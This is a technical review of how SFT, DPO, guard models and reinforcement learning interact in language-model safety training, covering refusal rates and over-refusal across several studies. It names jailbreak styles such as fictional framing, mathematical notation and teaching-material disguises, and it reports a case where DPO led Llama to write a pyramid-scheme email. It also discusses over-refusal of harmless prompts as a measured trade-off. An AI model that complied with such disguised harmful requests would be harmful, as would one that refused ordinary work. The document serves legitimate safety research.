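*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, covers six languages. The researchers trained three versions of Aya 23, an 8-billion-parameter multilingual model that already followed instructions, using about 35,000 answer pairs, 15% of which concerned safety. One version had SFT on the preferred answers, another had DPO alone, and the third had SFT and then DPO. On harmful prompts, GPT-4 rated 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with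 11.2% after SFT, 22.3% after DPO and 14.4% after both. Human annotators were much stricter (56.7%, 25.6%, 38.3% and 30.5% respectively), but their ratings put the models in the same order.

The two steps conflict, because DPO made the original model safer but the SFT model less safe. As judged by GPT-4, DPO after SFT increased unsafe responses by 3.2 points. This is nearly five times the standard error, although that error reflects variation from repeated sampling, not repeated training.

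Aakanksha and colleagues still recommend the combination because it did best on general requests. GPT-4 rated its answers better than the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% for SFT alone and 48% for DPO alone. As with OPT-350M, the second step made the model more helpful but slightly less safe.

The table gives the percentage of bad answers in each experiment, along with the percentages that the additive and proportional scales predict for the combined model. Lim and colleagues used TOXIGEN, an English test about 13 minority groups, to see whether the Singlish training carried over.

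| Model and measure | Untrained | SFT | DPO | Both | Additive prediction | Proportional prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, harmful answers | 58 | 52 | 64 | 56 | 58 | 57.4 |
| SEA-Lion, toxic answers | 50.5 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 8.1 | −33.3 | 1.4 |
| SEA-Lion, unsafe prompts not refused | 90.7 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 0.6 | −81.9 | 0.1 |
| SEA-Lion, toxic answers on TOXIGEN | 19.5 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 5.5 | −3.6 | 3.1 |
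| Aya 23, harmful answers (GPT-4) | 30.8 | 11.2 | 22.3 | 14.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Aya 23, harmful answers (humans) | 56.7 | 25.6 | 38.3 | 30.5 | 7.2 | 17.3 |

In every row from the two larger experiments, the combined model did worse than both predictions. It beat both single-step models in only two rows, both times by a little. As in Feng and Yang's experiment with GPT-2, the preferred answers in the DPO pairs were also SFT targets.

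The Aya 23 experiment also shows how much the result depends on the safety data. Aakanksha and colleagues distinguish global harms, which people recognise everywhere, from local harms, which take cultural knowledge to recognise, such as a question in Filipino about why the Badjao, an indigenous group, should not be educated. When the safety examples covered both kinds, adding DPO after SFT barely changed the rate of harmful responses to their original, human-written prompts (10.5% to 10.6% for local harms, 12.6% to 12.9% for global ones). When the examples covered only local harms, DPO lowered the rate from 10.9% to 7.6% for local harms and from 11.0% to 8.0% for global ones. The researchers had no firm explanation for this.

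### Safety from one step, fluency from the other

In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) leave a model's weights unchanged and train only a short prefix of 50 vectors, which software places before every prompt. The vectors work like extra tokens whose meaning training can adjust freely. For Llama-2-7B, they contain about 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the model's size, so a company could send them to customers as a safety patch.

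The training needs a second, safer model as a teacher. The SFT stage trains the prefix to make the original model reproduce the teacher's answers. The DPO stage uses the teacher's answers as the preferred ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. To avoid the kind of noisy pairs that Pant found, Arif and colleagues kept a pair only if the preferred answer had a low toxicity score and the rejected answer had a clearly higher one.

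They then compared prefixes trained with SFT alone, DPO alone and both, on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and fluency with perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. The SFT prefix kept the text fluent but left toxicity close to the original level. The DPO prefix reduced toxicity but sharply increased perplexity. The prefix trained with both gave low toxicity and a perplexity near the teacher's.

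Arif and colleagues present this comparison as a graph without printed values, so readers can't calculate the interaction from the paper, but invented numbers can illustrate the pattern. Suppose the toxicity score is 0.87 for the original model, 0.80 with SFT, 0.25 with DPO and 0.20 with both. The effects on toxicity are nearly additive, but only because DPO accounts for almost all of the reduction. Suppose also that the perplexities, in the same order, are 9, 9, 40 and 11. If the effects were additive, perplexity with both would be 40, so SFT has prevented most of the damage that DPO would have done to fluency.

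SFT and DPO are complementary because a developer who wants safe and fluent text needs both. Only DPO produces a large safety gain here, so this is not a case of two safety gains adding up. SFT does little to reduce toxicity and DPO worsens perplexity, so a developer who measured only toxicity or only perplexity would undervalue one of the steps.

The training records fit this account. Arif and colleagues tracked preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the patched model favours the teacher's answer over the original model's. It stayed near chance (50%) throughout SFT and rose only when DPO began. SFT had made the teacher's answers more likely without giving them a consistent lead over the original model's, as expected from a loss that has no term for rejected answers. The later rise is weaker evidence because DPO directly trains the model to favour the teacher's answers, so the evidence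 that the model's answers changed comes from the toxicity test.

Some of the safety gain from the DPO-only prefix may not be real, because incoherent text is rarely toxic. Arif and colleagues saw this in another experiment, where a prefix trained only against gender bias appeared to eliminate toxic answers. The text had become very repetitive, so they did not count the result as a safety improvement.

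The combined prefix also had a drawback, which was higher perplexity. With Llama-2-7B, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer in 25 attempts fell from 99.2% to 12.5%, while perplexity rose from 8.7 to 10.9. With Llama-3-8B, the share fell less, from 98.3% to 45.8%, and perplexity rose from 8.0 to 14.4, well above the teacher's 9.5.

In other cases, DPO can destroy the fluency gained through SFT. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, a West African language. All their models, including the untrained one, refused all 500 harmful prompts. The untrained model scored so well because it could barely write Hausa. Its refusals scored 0.02 for language quality on a scale from 0 to 1.

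SFT on 10,000 examples raised the quality score to 0.35, but it also raised over-refusal from 9.6% to 24.5%. DPO then reduced over-refusal to 11.0%, but the quality score fell to 0.04. With 3,000 human-corrected examples, over-refusal fell from 40.5% after SFT to 11.0% after DPO, and the quality score fell from 0.24 to 0.02.

Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that a model learns how to refuse from SFT and when to refuse from DPO. But DPO may have mostly undone the effects of SFT, since the models resembled the untrained model in over-refusal, language quality and helpfulness after DPO. The harmful prompts can't show which explanation is right, because every model refused all of them.

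### How the starting point changes DPO

Adding SFT before DPO can make a model much safer, even where DPO adds little to the safety of an SFT model. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and then ran DPO on SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs with safety labels. DPO raised the share of safe answers from 41.6% to 55.4%. The share reached 71.8% when they added a second round of SFT, on the safe answers from SafeRLHF, before DPO.

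They attribute the weak first result to a mismatch between the answers the model tends to write and the answers in the pairs. Their argument uses a model with three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. If DPO changes these two probabilities to $a$ and $b$, the loss is

$$\log\big(1 + (b/a)^{\beta}\big)$$

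This loss reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. A model that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time has the same loss as one that always gives the first. The third answer never appeared in the data and could be anything. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, Xu and colleagues saw DPO raise the probability of one such unseen answer from 0.11 to 0.23. SFT on the safe answers doesn't remove this weakness, but it moves the model towards the kind of text that the pairs cover.

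The extra SFT could also have helped more simply, by making the model safer before DPO began. Separating these explanations requires the safety rate of the model with the extra SFT and no DPO. Xu and colleagues don't report it with the other figures, but elsewhere in the paper they list an SFT version of Llama 2 with a safety rate of 52.1%. If this is the same model, the additive prediction for both steps is 52.1 + 55.4 − 41.6 = 65.9%, and the actual rate of 71.8% is about 6 points higher. The result is also better than the proportional prediction, with 28.2% unsafe answers instead of 36.6%. This would make it the only experiment here in which SFT and DPO clearly achieved more together than their separate effects predict, but we can only guess that the 52.1% describes the same model.

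The quality of the pairs mattered more than the extra SFT. When Xu and colleagues removed pairs in which both answers were unsafe, the safety rate rose from 71.8% to 80.8%. Removing pairs in which both were safe brought it to 95.8%, but the helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86, because those pairs had taught the model to choose the more useful of two safe answers.

Aakanksha and colleagues also found that DPO produced a safer model when it started from an SFT model rather than the original one. The difference in harmful answers was 10.1 points with their usual data, 8.2 points when all the data concerned safety, and 9.6 points when none did. Here the better explanation is that the final model inherited its safety from SFT, because with the usual data the SFT model was safer before DPO than after it.

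DPO may not improve safety at all without safety SFT. Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times during the Manacá-1B project, but the model still complied with harmful requests each time. They then turned to SFT on safety examples, which stopped it from doing so.

### DPO after SFT on jailbreak prompts

*Self-Guided Defense* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, after SFT and again after DPO. The tests used jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Both are smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

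Their method, SGASA, starts from ten example prompts per type of jailbreak, half harmful and half harmless but in the same style. The model compares the examples, writes its own safety guidelines, generates about 5,000 similar prompts and answers them with the guidelines in its context. Wang and colleagues used 500 of these answers for SFT and 200 preference pairs for DPO, with each set split evenly between harmful and harmless prompts. In the preference pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal for harmful prompts and a useful answer, rather than a refusal, for harmless ones.

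They trained and tested each model separately on three kinds of jailbreak. WildJailbreak contains roundabout or fictional framings, MathPrompt turns requests into mathematical notation, and MaliciousEducator presents them as teaching material. The table gives the percentages for the untrained model, after SFT, and after SFT and DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. (Wang and colleagues label the last of these "DPO".)

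| Jailbreak | Model | Unsafe answers | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | Qwen | 57.6 → 26.2 → 23.3 | 5.7 → 14.3 → 7.6 |
| WildJailbreak | Llama | 45.7 → 11.0 → 10.0 | 1.0 → 16.2 → 13.5 |
| MathPrompt | Qwen | 37.3 → 23.3 → 12.0 | 0 → 16.7 → 15.3 |
| MathPrompt | Llama | 30.4 → 22.3 → 7.3 | 0 → 16.2 → 7.3 |
| MaliciousEducator | Qwen | 88.9 → 28.9 → 20.0 | 0 → 2.3 → 0 |
| MaliciousEducator | Llama | 82.2 → 17.8 → 17.8 | 0 → 2.2 → 0 |

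SFT made the models safer in every case but also raised over-refusal. DPO then lowered over-refusal in all six cases and unsafe answers in five. Many of the individual changes are small. On WildJailbreak, for example, the Qwen model gave unsafe answers to six fewer of the 210 harmful prompts after DPO, and the Llama model to two fewer. The drops on MathPrompt, 11 and 15 points with standard errors of about 4, are harder to attribute to chance. The consistency of the results is also some evidence of an effect, since each row comes from separate training runs. If DPO had no effect on over-refusal, the chance of it falling in all six cases would be about 1 in 64.

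The extra training alone probably doesn't explain this. When Wang and colleagues increased the SFT data from 200 to 800 examples, the models became safer but refused slightly more harmless prompts. Adding DPO with only 200 additional pairs made the models safer and reduced those refusals. How DPO would have performed without SFT is unknown. Wang and colleagues tested a DPO-only model as a rival method, but its training answers came from the model without the guidelines, so it can't be compared directly with the other three versions.

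Lim and colleagues attributed SEA-Lion's over-refusal to their DPO pairs, which all rewarded refusal, so the model began to refuse harmless prompts too. The SGASA result fits this explanation, because half of its pairs penalised refusal and over-refusal fell. Changing the balance between the two kinds of pair partly trades over-refusal against unsafe answers. As Wang and colleagues raised the share of harmless prompts in the DPO data for the Llama model on WildJailbreak, over-refusal fell from 15.7% to 11.4%, but unsafe answers rose from 8.6% to 12.4%. The right balance also depends on the model. Zbib and colleagues found that DPO after SFT made some of their Arabic-language models refuse more and others refuse less.

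## Does adding DPO after fine-tuning help every model?

Adding DPO after SFT does not help every model. In an experiment with Arabic prompts, nearly identical DPO training made three models refuse less and another refuse more. In several open training recipes, the average safety score fell at the DPO stage.

### Five models tested in Arabic

Zbib and colleagues trained five chat models and measured how often each refused harmful prompts and how often it refused harmless ones (over-refusal). ALLaM and Fanar specialise in Arabic, while Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B) are multilingual. All five already refused 70% to 86% of harmful prompts before the extra training. The test set was the human-written part of AraSafe, an Arabic safety benchmark, and contained 10,823 harmless prompts and 1,254 harmful ones. The study covers 130 training runs.

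A classifier, Qwen3Guard, decided whether each answer was a refusal. To check it, two people labelled 300 answers and agreed on 89.0% of them. Qwen3Guard matched their final labels 88.7% of the time. A second judge, Aya Expanse 32B, matched them 91.0% of the time, but the difference is not conclusive. Qwen3Guard's errors made the models look better than the human labels did. On a balanced part of the sample, over-refusal was 16.7% by Qwen3Guard's labels and 23.3% by the human labels, while refusal of harmful prompts was 82.0% by Qwen3Guard's labels and 76.7% by the human labels. These errors are as large as many of the effects in the study, though they matter less when the same judge scores every model being compared.

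In the human check, 44 answers to harmful prompts were not effective refusals. Of these, 25 were harmful, nine mixed a refusal with harmful content, six were confused or irrelevant, and four steered the user towards something safe.

Zbib and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on refusals alone. After ten training steps, or 320 examples, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of harmless prompts. The Qwen models refused more than 80% by step 30. Every example ended in a refusal, so the loss did not reward the models for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

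They then mixed the refusals with helpful answers to harmless prompts, in different ratios across runs. When the share of refusals in ALLaM's data fell from 30% to 5%, over-refusal fell from 28.1% to 17.7%, while refusal of harmful prompts fell only from 94.7% to 92.4%. Fanar needed a larger share of refusals, because with 5% it refused only 79.0% of harmful prompts. For each model, the group selected the run with the least over-refusal among those that refused at least 90% of harmful prompts. The selected runs refused about 90–93% of harmful prompts and 14–23% of harmless ones. Repeating them with two more seeds gave similar results, although Fanar missed the 90% target in one of its three runs. Among the runs tested, going from 90% to 95% increased over-refusal by 8 to 23 points, and no Fanar run reached 95%.

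The helpful examples may have mattered mainly because they made the result stable. After ten steps of refusal-only training, Qwen 7B refused 18.4% of harmless prompts and 92.0% of harmful ones, rates almost identical to those of its selected mixed run, but five steps later it refused 38.6% of harmless prompts.

### DPO moved the models in opposite directions

The DPO stage used 20,000 preference pairs, half with harmful prompts and half with harmless ones. For harmful prompts, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was harmful. For harmless prompts, in the main version of the data, the preferred answer was helpful and the rejected answer was a refusal. Each cell in the table gives over-refusal first, then harmful-prompt refusal, both in per cent. The last column shows the effect of an inference guard, a separate safety model that runs alongside the chat model.

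| Model | Original | SFT | SFT and DPO | SFT and guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 19.4 / 86.2 | 16.5 / 92.3 | 16.3 / 88.1 | 16.9 / 89.2 |
| Fanar | 28.8 / 74.7 | 14.0 / 90.0 | not measured | 22.0 / 93.7 |
| Llama | 10.6 / 79.6 | 22.0 / 92.8 | 31.3 / 96.2 | 18.5 / 89.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 9.5 / 71.1 | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.9 / 86.1 | 14.8 / 82.4 |
| Qwen 7B | 8.3 / 69.9 | 18.6 / 92.4 | 13.7 / 89.5 | 11.6 / 86.9 |

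After DPO, ALLaM and both Qwen models refused fewer prompts of both kinds, and Llama refused more of both. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because the group ran DPO three times on each model, with the training file in a different order each time, and each model's three results were within a point of each other on both refusal rates.

The study also plots a DPO result for Fanar, 29.7 / 97.5, but this is an estimate. Zbib and colleagues took Fanar's measured result with another version of the DPO data, 30.1 / 97.2, and added the typical difference between the two versions' results in the other models. They exclude the estimate from their conclusions. The measured result suggests that Fanar moved in the same direction as Llama, though the comparison with Fanar's SFT model may not be exact.

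Neither direction is plainly an improvement. After DPO, Qwen 7B refused about 530 fewer harmless prompts but also 37 fewer harmful ones. Llama refused 42 more harmful prompts but also about 1,000 more harmless ones. Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful prompts are and how much worse a missed refusal is than an unnecessary one. If a share $h$ of prompts is harmful and a missed refusal is $c$ times as bad, DPO is worthwhile for Qwen 7B when

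$$(1-h) \times 4.9 > h \times c \times 2.9$$

The left side is the benefit from less over-refusal, and the right side is the harm from the extra missed refusals. If 1% of prompts are harmful, DPO is worthwhile for Qwen 7B when $c$ is below about 167. For Llama, DPO reduces missed refusals by 3.4 points but increases over-refusal by 9.3 points, so it is worthwhile only when $c$ is above about 271. DPO is therefore worthwhile only for Qwen 7B when $c$ is 100, for neither model when it is 200, and only for Llama when it is 400. No value of $c$ makes DPO worthwhile for both models, whatever the share of harmful prompts.

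For Qwen 7B, SFT alone apparently could not have produced the same balance as DPO, since none of the reported SFT runs came close to 13.7 / 89.5. For Llama, an SFT run with twice the share of refusals in its data scored 31.2 / 95.3, within a point of the DPO result, so a developer who wanted that balance could have changed the SFT mixture and skipped DPO. ALLaM gained almost nothing from DPO, which lowered over-refusal by 0.2 points and harmful-prompt refusal by 4.2.

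The design of the pairs doesn't explain why over-refusal moved in different directions. In the earlier experiments with SEA-Lion and SGASA, over-refusal rose when every pair rewarded refusal and fell when half the pairs penalised it. Half the pairs penalised refusal here too, but Llama's over-refusal rose by 9 points. The results hardly changed when the group tried a version in which the harmless pairs compared two helpful answers, so that no pair penalised refusal. In comparable runs, Qwen 7B's over-refusal was 14.7% with this version and 13.8% with the main one, while Llama's was 28.3% and 31.3%.

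One possible reason is that Zbib and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from separate collections, whereas SGASA's shared a style. A model could have learned to tell the collections apart without learning much about borderline requests. The study did not test this.

In one case, DPO's results also varied widely between similar runs. With the version that compared two helpful answers, Llama refused 74.8% of harmless prompts after one run and 29.5% after another that used the same data in a different file order. The file order may not be the cause, because the training software reshuffled the data.

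Zbib and colleagues conclude that developers should treat DPO as an option to test on each model. They recommend first setting a target for both refusal rates, then keeping only the steps that bring the model closer to it.

### A guard that helped before SFT but not after

Zbib and colleagues also ran a full factorial test of SFT and the guard, which was Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta.

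Before SFT, the guard raised harmful-prompt refusal in all five models, by 0.5 to 2.1 points in four of them and by 7.5 points in Fanar, whose over-refusal also fell from 28.8% to 5.4%. After SFT, the guard lowered harmful-prompt refusal in every model except Fanar. For Qwen 3B, the guard alone added 1.7 points and SFT alone added 21.7. If these gains added up, the model would refuse 94.5% of harmful prompts with both. It refused 82.4%, an interaction of −12 points. This is also below the 92.8% it reached with SFT alone, so the two methods conflict rather than merely overlap.

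With the guard, four models refused fewer harmful prompts. Three of them also over-refused less, a trade-off similar to the one DPO produced in the Qwen models. The fourth, ALLaM, became slightly worse on both rates. Fanar's harmful-prompt refusal rose from 90.0% to 93.7%, but its over-refusal rose by 8 points.

A guard that only blocks answers can only add refusals, so the drop in refusals here is odd. Either some refusals became other kinds of answer in this set-up, or the judge didn't count the guard's own messages as refusals. Llama Guard 3 doesn't officially support Arabic, so the results are weak evidence of how a guard designed for Arabic would perform.

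The training data are another limitation. The harmful prompts were machine translations from English into Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language. The group also tested the SFT models on Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin script. SFT raised harmful-prompt refusal in all five models, but only from 30.0% to 43.3% for Qwen 7B, and no model reached 90%. The translated data may have limited these gains, but no model was trained on Arabizi for comparison. The judge was also less accurate on Arabizi, matching the human labels only 77.5% of the time.

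### Safety scores in open training recipes

Some developers publish a version of their model after each training stage, so we can track how its safety score changes. They don't include a DPO-only model, so we can measure only what DPO adds after SFT.

An early example is Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's Llama 3.1 models. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. The institute's later Olmo 3 family uses the same order of stages. It includes reasoning models, called Think, and Instruct models, which answer directly.

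The table shows the average safety score after each stage, from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The scores for both families come from the same six development tests.

| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |
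| Olmo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |

Safety fell at the DPO stage in all three sizes of Lambert and colleagues' model, and the safest version of each was the one with SFT alone. The average over all benchmarks did improve for the 8B model, from 60.6 after SFT to 64.7 after DPO and 65.1 after reinforcement learning. Lambert and colleagues write that their checkpoints show how each stage helped to improve the model's core skills, including safety, which is fair for the overall average but not for safety itself.

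*Olmo 3* claims gains at each stage for its Think models, and their safety averages support this, although the 32B model gained only half a point from DPO. By contrast, the 7B Instruct model's average barely changed with DPO and then fell, while the 32B Instruct model lost 3.2 points with DPO and recovered little of that afterwards.

### What the averages hide

The Instruct models' scores on individual tests changed much more than their averages. Each cell in the table below gives the score after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

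| Test and measure | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, safe answers to harmful requests (%) | 87.7 → 94.3 → 94.9 | 90.5 → 93.9 → 96.0 |
| DoAnythingNow, harmful requests refused (%) | 90.0 → 82.9 → 75.2 | 93.6 → 84.9 → 85.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful prompts refused (%) | 80.9 → 72.5 → 69.1 | 83.5 → 51.5 → 60.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts refused (%) | 11.9 → 3.6 → 2.0 | 13.1 → 0.4 → 1.2 |
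| StrongREJECT, safety score | 93.5 → 89.2 → 88.1 | 95.5 → 89.3 → 91.7 |

DPO improved the results on HarmBench, which consists mostly of undisguised harmful requests. But it made refusals less common on DoAnythingNow, which puts similar requests inside a well-known family of jailbreaks. The largest change was on WildJailbreak, where the 32B model refused 83.5% of the 2,000 harmful prompts after SFT but only 51.5% after DPO. Over-refusal on the same test fell from 13.1% to 0.4%.

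This is the same trade that DPO made for the Qwen models in Arabic, but more extreme. The published average partly hides it, because WildJailbreak is one of six tests and its score averages the results on harmful and harmless prompts. The 32-point fall in refusals of harmful prompts therefore lowered the overall average by only 2.7 points, and the improvement on harmless prompts offset about 1 point of that.

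Other safe answers may have replaced some of the lost refusals. The WildJailbreak and DoAnythingNow scores count refusals, whereas the HarmBench score counts safe answers, which may partly explain why the results differ. StrongREJECT uses a classifier to rate how far an answer complies with a forbidden request. Its safety score fell by 4.3 points for the 7B model and 6.2 for the 32B model, so at least some of the new answers were probably harmful. StrongREJECT is also one of four safety tests that the developers kept out of the average and did not use during development.

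The largest safety gain in these recipes came from longer reinforcement learning, not from DPO. The developers continued training the 32B Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. A table in *Olmo 3* shows that the safety average rose from 68.8 to 83.6, although the text highlights gains in mathematics, reasoning and instruction following and describes most other benchmarks as largely unchanged. Refusals of harmful WildJailbreak prompts rose from 25.6% to 71.7%, and over-refusal on that test rose from 0.3% to 7.7%. The data for this stage covered mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, so the change in refusals seems to have been a side effect.

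### Which answers did the preference pairs favour?

A likely reason for the falls at the DPO stage is that the preference pairs rewarded general quality. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues compared answers from their SFT model with answers from other models and labelled the better one. About 15% of the prompts in their DPO pool came from safety datasets, compared with about 10% for the Olmo 3 Instruct models, but neither method required the preferred answer to be a refusal. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar recipe for the older OLMo 2 1B, in which some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT but no source of pairs is labelled as safety data.

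*Olmo 3* describes two main ways of making preference pairs. One takes the preferred answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected answer from a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B. The idea is that a clear difference in quality teaches more than two good answers would. In the other, GPT-4.1 judges four answers from different models, and the best is paired with the worst. The developers chose the mixture of prompts by comparing candidate mixtures on general benchmarks. The published comparisons cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat, but not safety.

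Qwen3 32B was also much less cautious than the Olmo model it helped to train. In the Olmo team's tests, it refused only 25.7% of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts with its reasoning mode off, as it was when it wrote the preferred answers. The 32B Instruct model refused 83.5% after SFT. The preferred answers to prompts of this kind may often have complied, and DPO lowered the Instruct model's refusal rate to 51.5%. The 32B Think model already refused few of these prompts after SFT (17.6%, close to the 12.6% of Qwen3 32B in reasoning mode), and DPO left its rate almost unchanged at 17.5%.

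The HarmBench results don't fit this explanation. Qwen3 32B gave safe answers to 77.3% of the benchmark's prompts with reasoning off, yet DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's score from 90.5% to 93.9%. The preferred answers may explain the lost refusals on jailbreaks, but not every change. Apart from the choice of pairs, the way DPO's loss treats probabilities can also lower refusals.

Pairs chosen for helpfulness don't always reduce safety. Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Swiss research institutions, uses a different order of stages, with reinforcement learning before DPO. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that preference training raised the safety average by 3.9 points for the 8B model and 5.4 points for the 70B model. They also report improvements in mathematics, reasoning, chat and tool use.

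Xu and colleagues took their prompts from the Olmo 3 Instruct preference data but discarded the original answers. During training, the model wrote 8 or 12 answers to each prompt, a judge model scored them for helpfulness alone, and the best and worst formed the pair. The 70B model first had an extra round of DPO on answers from 24 other models, which a judge scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Safety was not a criterion in either case, although the judge may have counted a good refusal as helpful. It may also matter that most of the training used the model's own answers, so the preferred answer could not be more compliant than anything the model produced. The two recipes also differ in base models, stage order and safety tests, so we cannot tell which difference was responsible.

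The SFT model's safety score may matter too. Across the seven Tülu and Olmo models, DPO reduced the safety average most in those that scored highest after SFT. The two Tülu models that scored 93 and 94 after SFT lost between 5 and 6 points, while the two Think models, which scored about 65, gained between 0.5 and 2. A very cautious model has more refusals to lose when the preference pairs reward general quality. But seven models from two related recipes are weak evidence. The starting score also can't be the whole explanation, because in the Arabic results ALLaM, Llama and the two Qwen models all refused between 92% and 93% of harmful prompts after SFT, yet DPO moved Llama in the opposite direction from the other three.

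Differences from before SFT may also persist. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave identical SFT and DPO to versions of one base model that differed only in the last part of their pretraining. After DPO, the version with safety-related pretraining scored slightly lower on general multiple-choice tests, which the paper attributes to pretraining because the later stages were the same. The models in the Arabic study differed much more, including in developer, size and previous safety training. Any of these differences could have determined which way DPO moved them.

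## Why can DPO leave behaviour unchanged or make it less safe?

DPO's training metrics can improve while the model keeps complying with harmful requests, or starts complying with more of them. This can happen because the loss depends only on the relative likelihood of two fixed answers, and the model may give a different, harmful one.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose that after DPO the preferred answer has a log-ratio of −5 and the rejected one −10. The gap is 5, the same as for log-ratios of 0 and −5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss is 0.47 in both cases. But the two cases have very different effects on the model. In the table, the reference model starts with a 40% chance of giving the preferred refusal and a 20% chance of giving the rejected harmful answer.

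| Log-ratios (preferred, rejected) | Preferred refusal | Rejected harmful answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 0, −5 | 40% | 0.13% | 59.9% |
| −5, −10 | 0.27% | 0.001% | 99.7% |

In the last row, almost all the probability has moved outside the pair, to answers that the loss does not directly constrain. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example differently worded refusals, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

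They first showed that this can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred words, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt and repeated this with ten different prompts. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the largest drop in the probability of "No" was, on average, from 0.85 to 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40.

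The shift to the opposite answer didn't last. By step 25, the token with the biggest gain in OLMo-1B was "no" with a space in front, which is a separate token. In Gemma-2B, "No" also dipped during training but was more likely after 100 steps than at the start. The experiment shows that displacement doesn't require long answers, conflicting pairs or even SFT, since base models gave similar results, but not that a model will settle on the opposite answer.

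"Yes" can gain probability because of how a model represents words, storing a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Razin and colleagues show that, in this simple case, DPO most increases the probability of tokens whose vectors align best with the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Subtracting can cancel much of what the two words have in common, including their negative meaning. In Gemma-2B, the difference had a length of 0.16 along the direction of "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it, so training mostly pushed the model in directions unrelated to "No".

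### When both answers are refusals

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to make Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most harmful requests, refuse more. For each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark, they sampled two answers from the model and had a judge model label each as a refusal or a non-refusal. They ranked refusals above non-refusals. If both answers had the same label, a general reward model picked the better one.

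For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, DPO reduced the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts.

One prompt was a request for an email to draw retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were nearly identical refusals, one beginning "I cannot" and the other "I can't", but after DPO the model wrote the email.

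The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 59 in Gemma and 48 in Llama. A fall of 48 makes a single answer about $10^{21}$ times less likely. The usual trade-off with helpfulness doesn't explain the result, because the data contained no harmless prompts. The reward model doesn't explain it either, because picking the preferred answer at random when both answers were of the same kind gave similar results.

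Developers who run DPO after successful safety SFT risk training mostly on pairs in which both answers are refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two sampled answers will both be refusals 81% of the time. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this by building each pair from one refusal and one harmful answer, which left them with few pairs. A developer who keeps every pair gets more data, but most of it may weaken the refusals that SFT taught.

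### Measuring similarity with the CHES score

An update on one pair has two effects on the preferred answer. Raising that answer makes it more likely, but lowering a similar rejected answer makes it less likely. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, the preferred answer's log-probability changes in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l \rangle$$

The first term is never negative. The second is large when weight changes that make one answer more likely also make the other more likely. If the second term exceeds the first, the preferred answer becomes less likely even though the gap between the two answers still grows.

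Razin and colleagues turned this into a score that is cheaper to calculate. Before predicting each token, a model condenses the text so far into a vector known as a hidden embedding. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score adds up these vectors over each answer and compares the sums:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l \rangle - \|s_w\|^2$$

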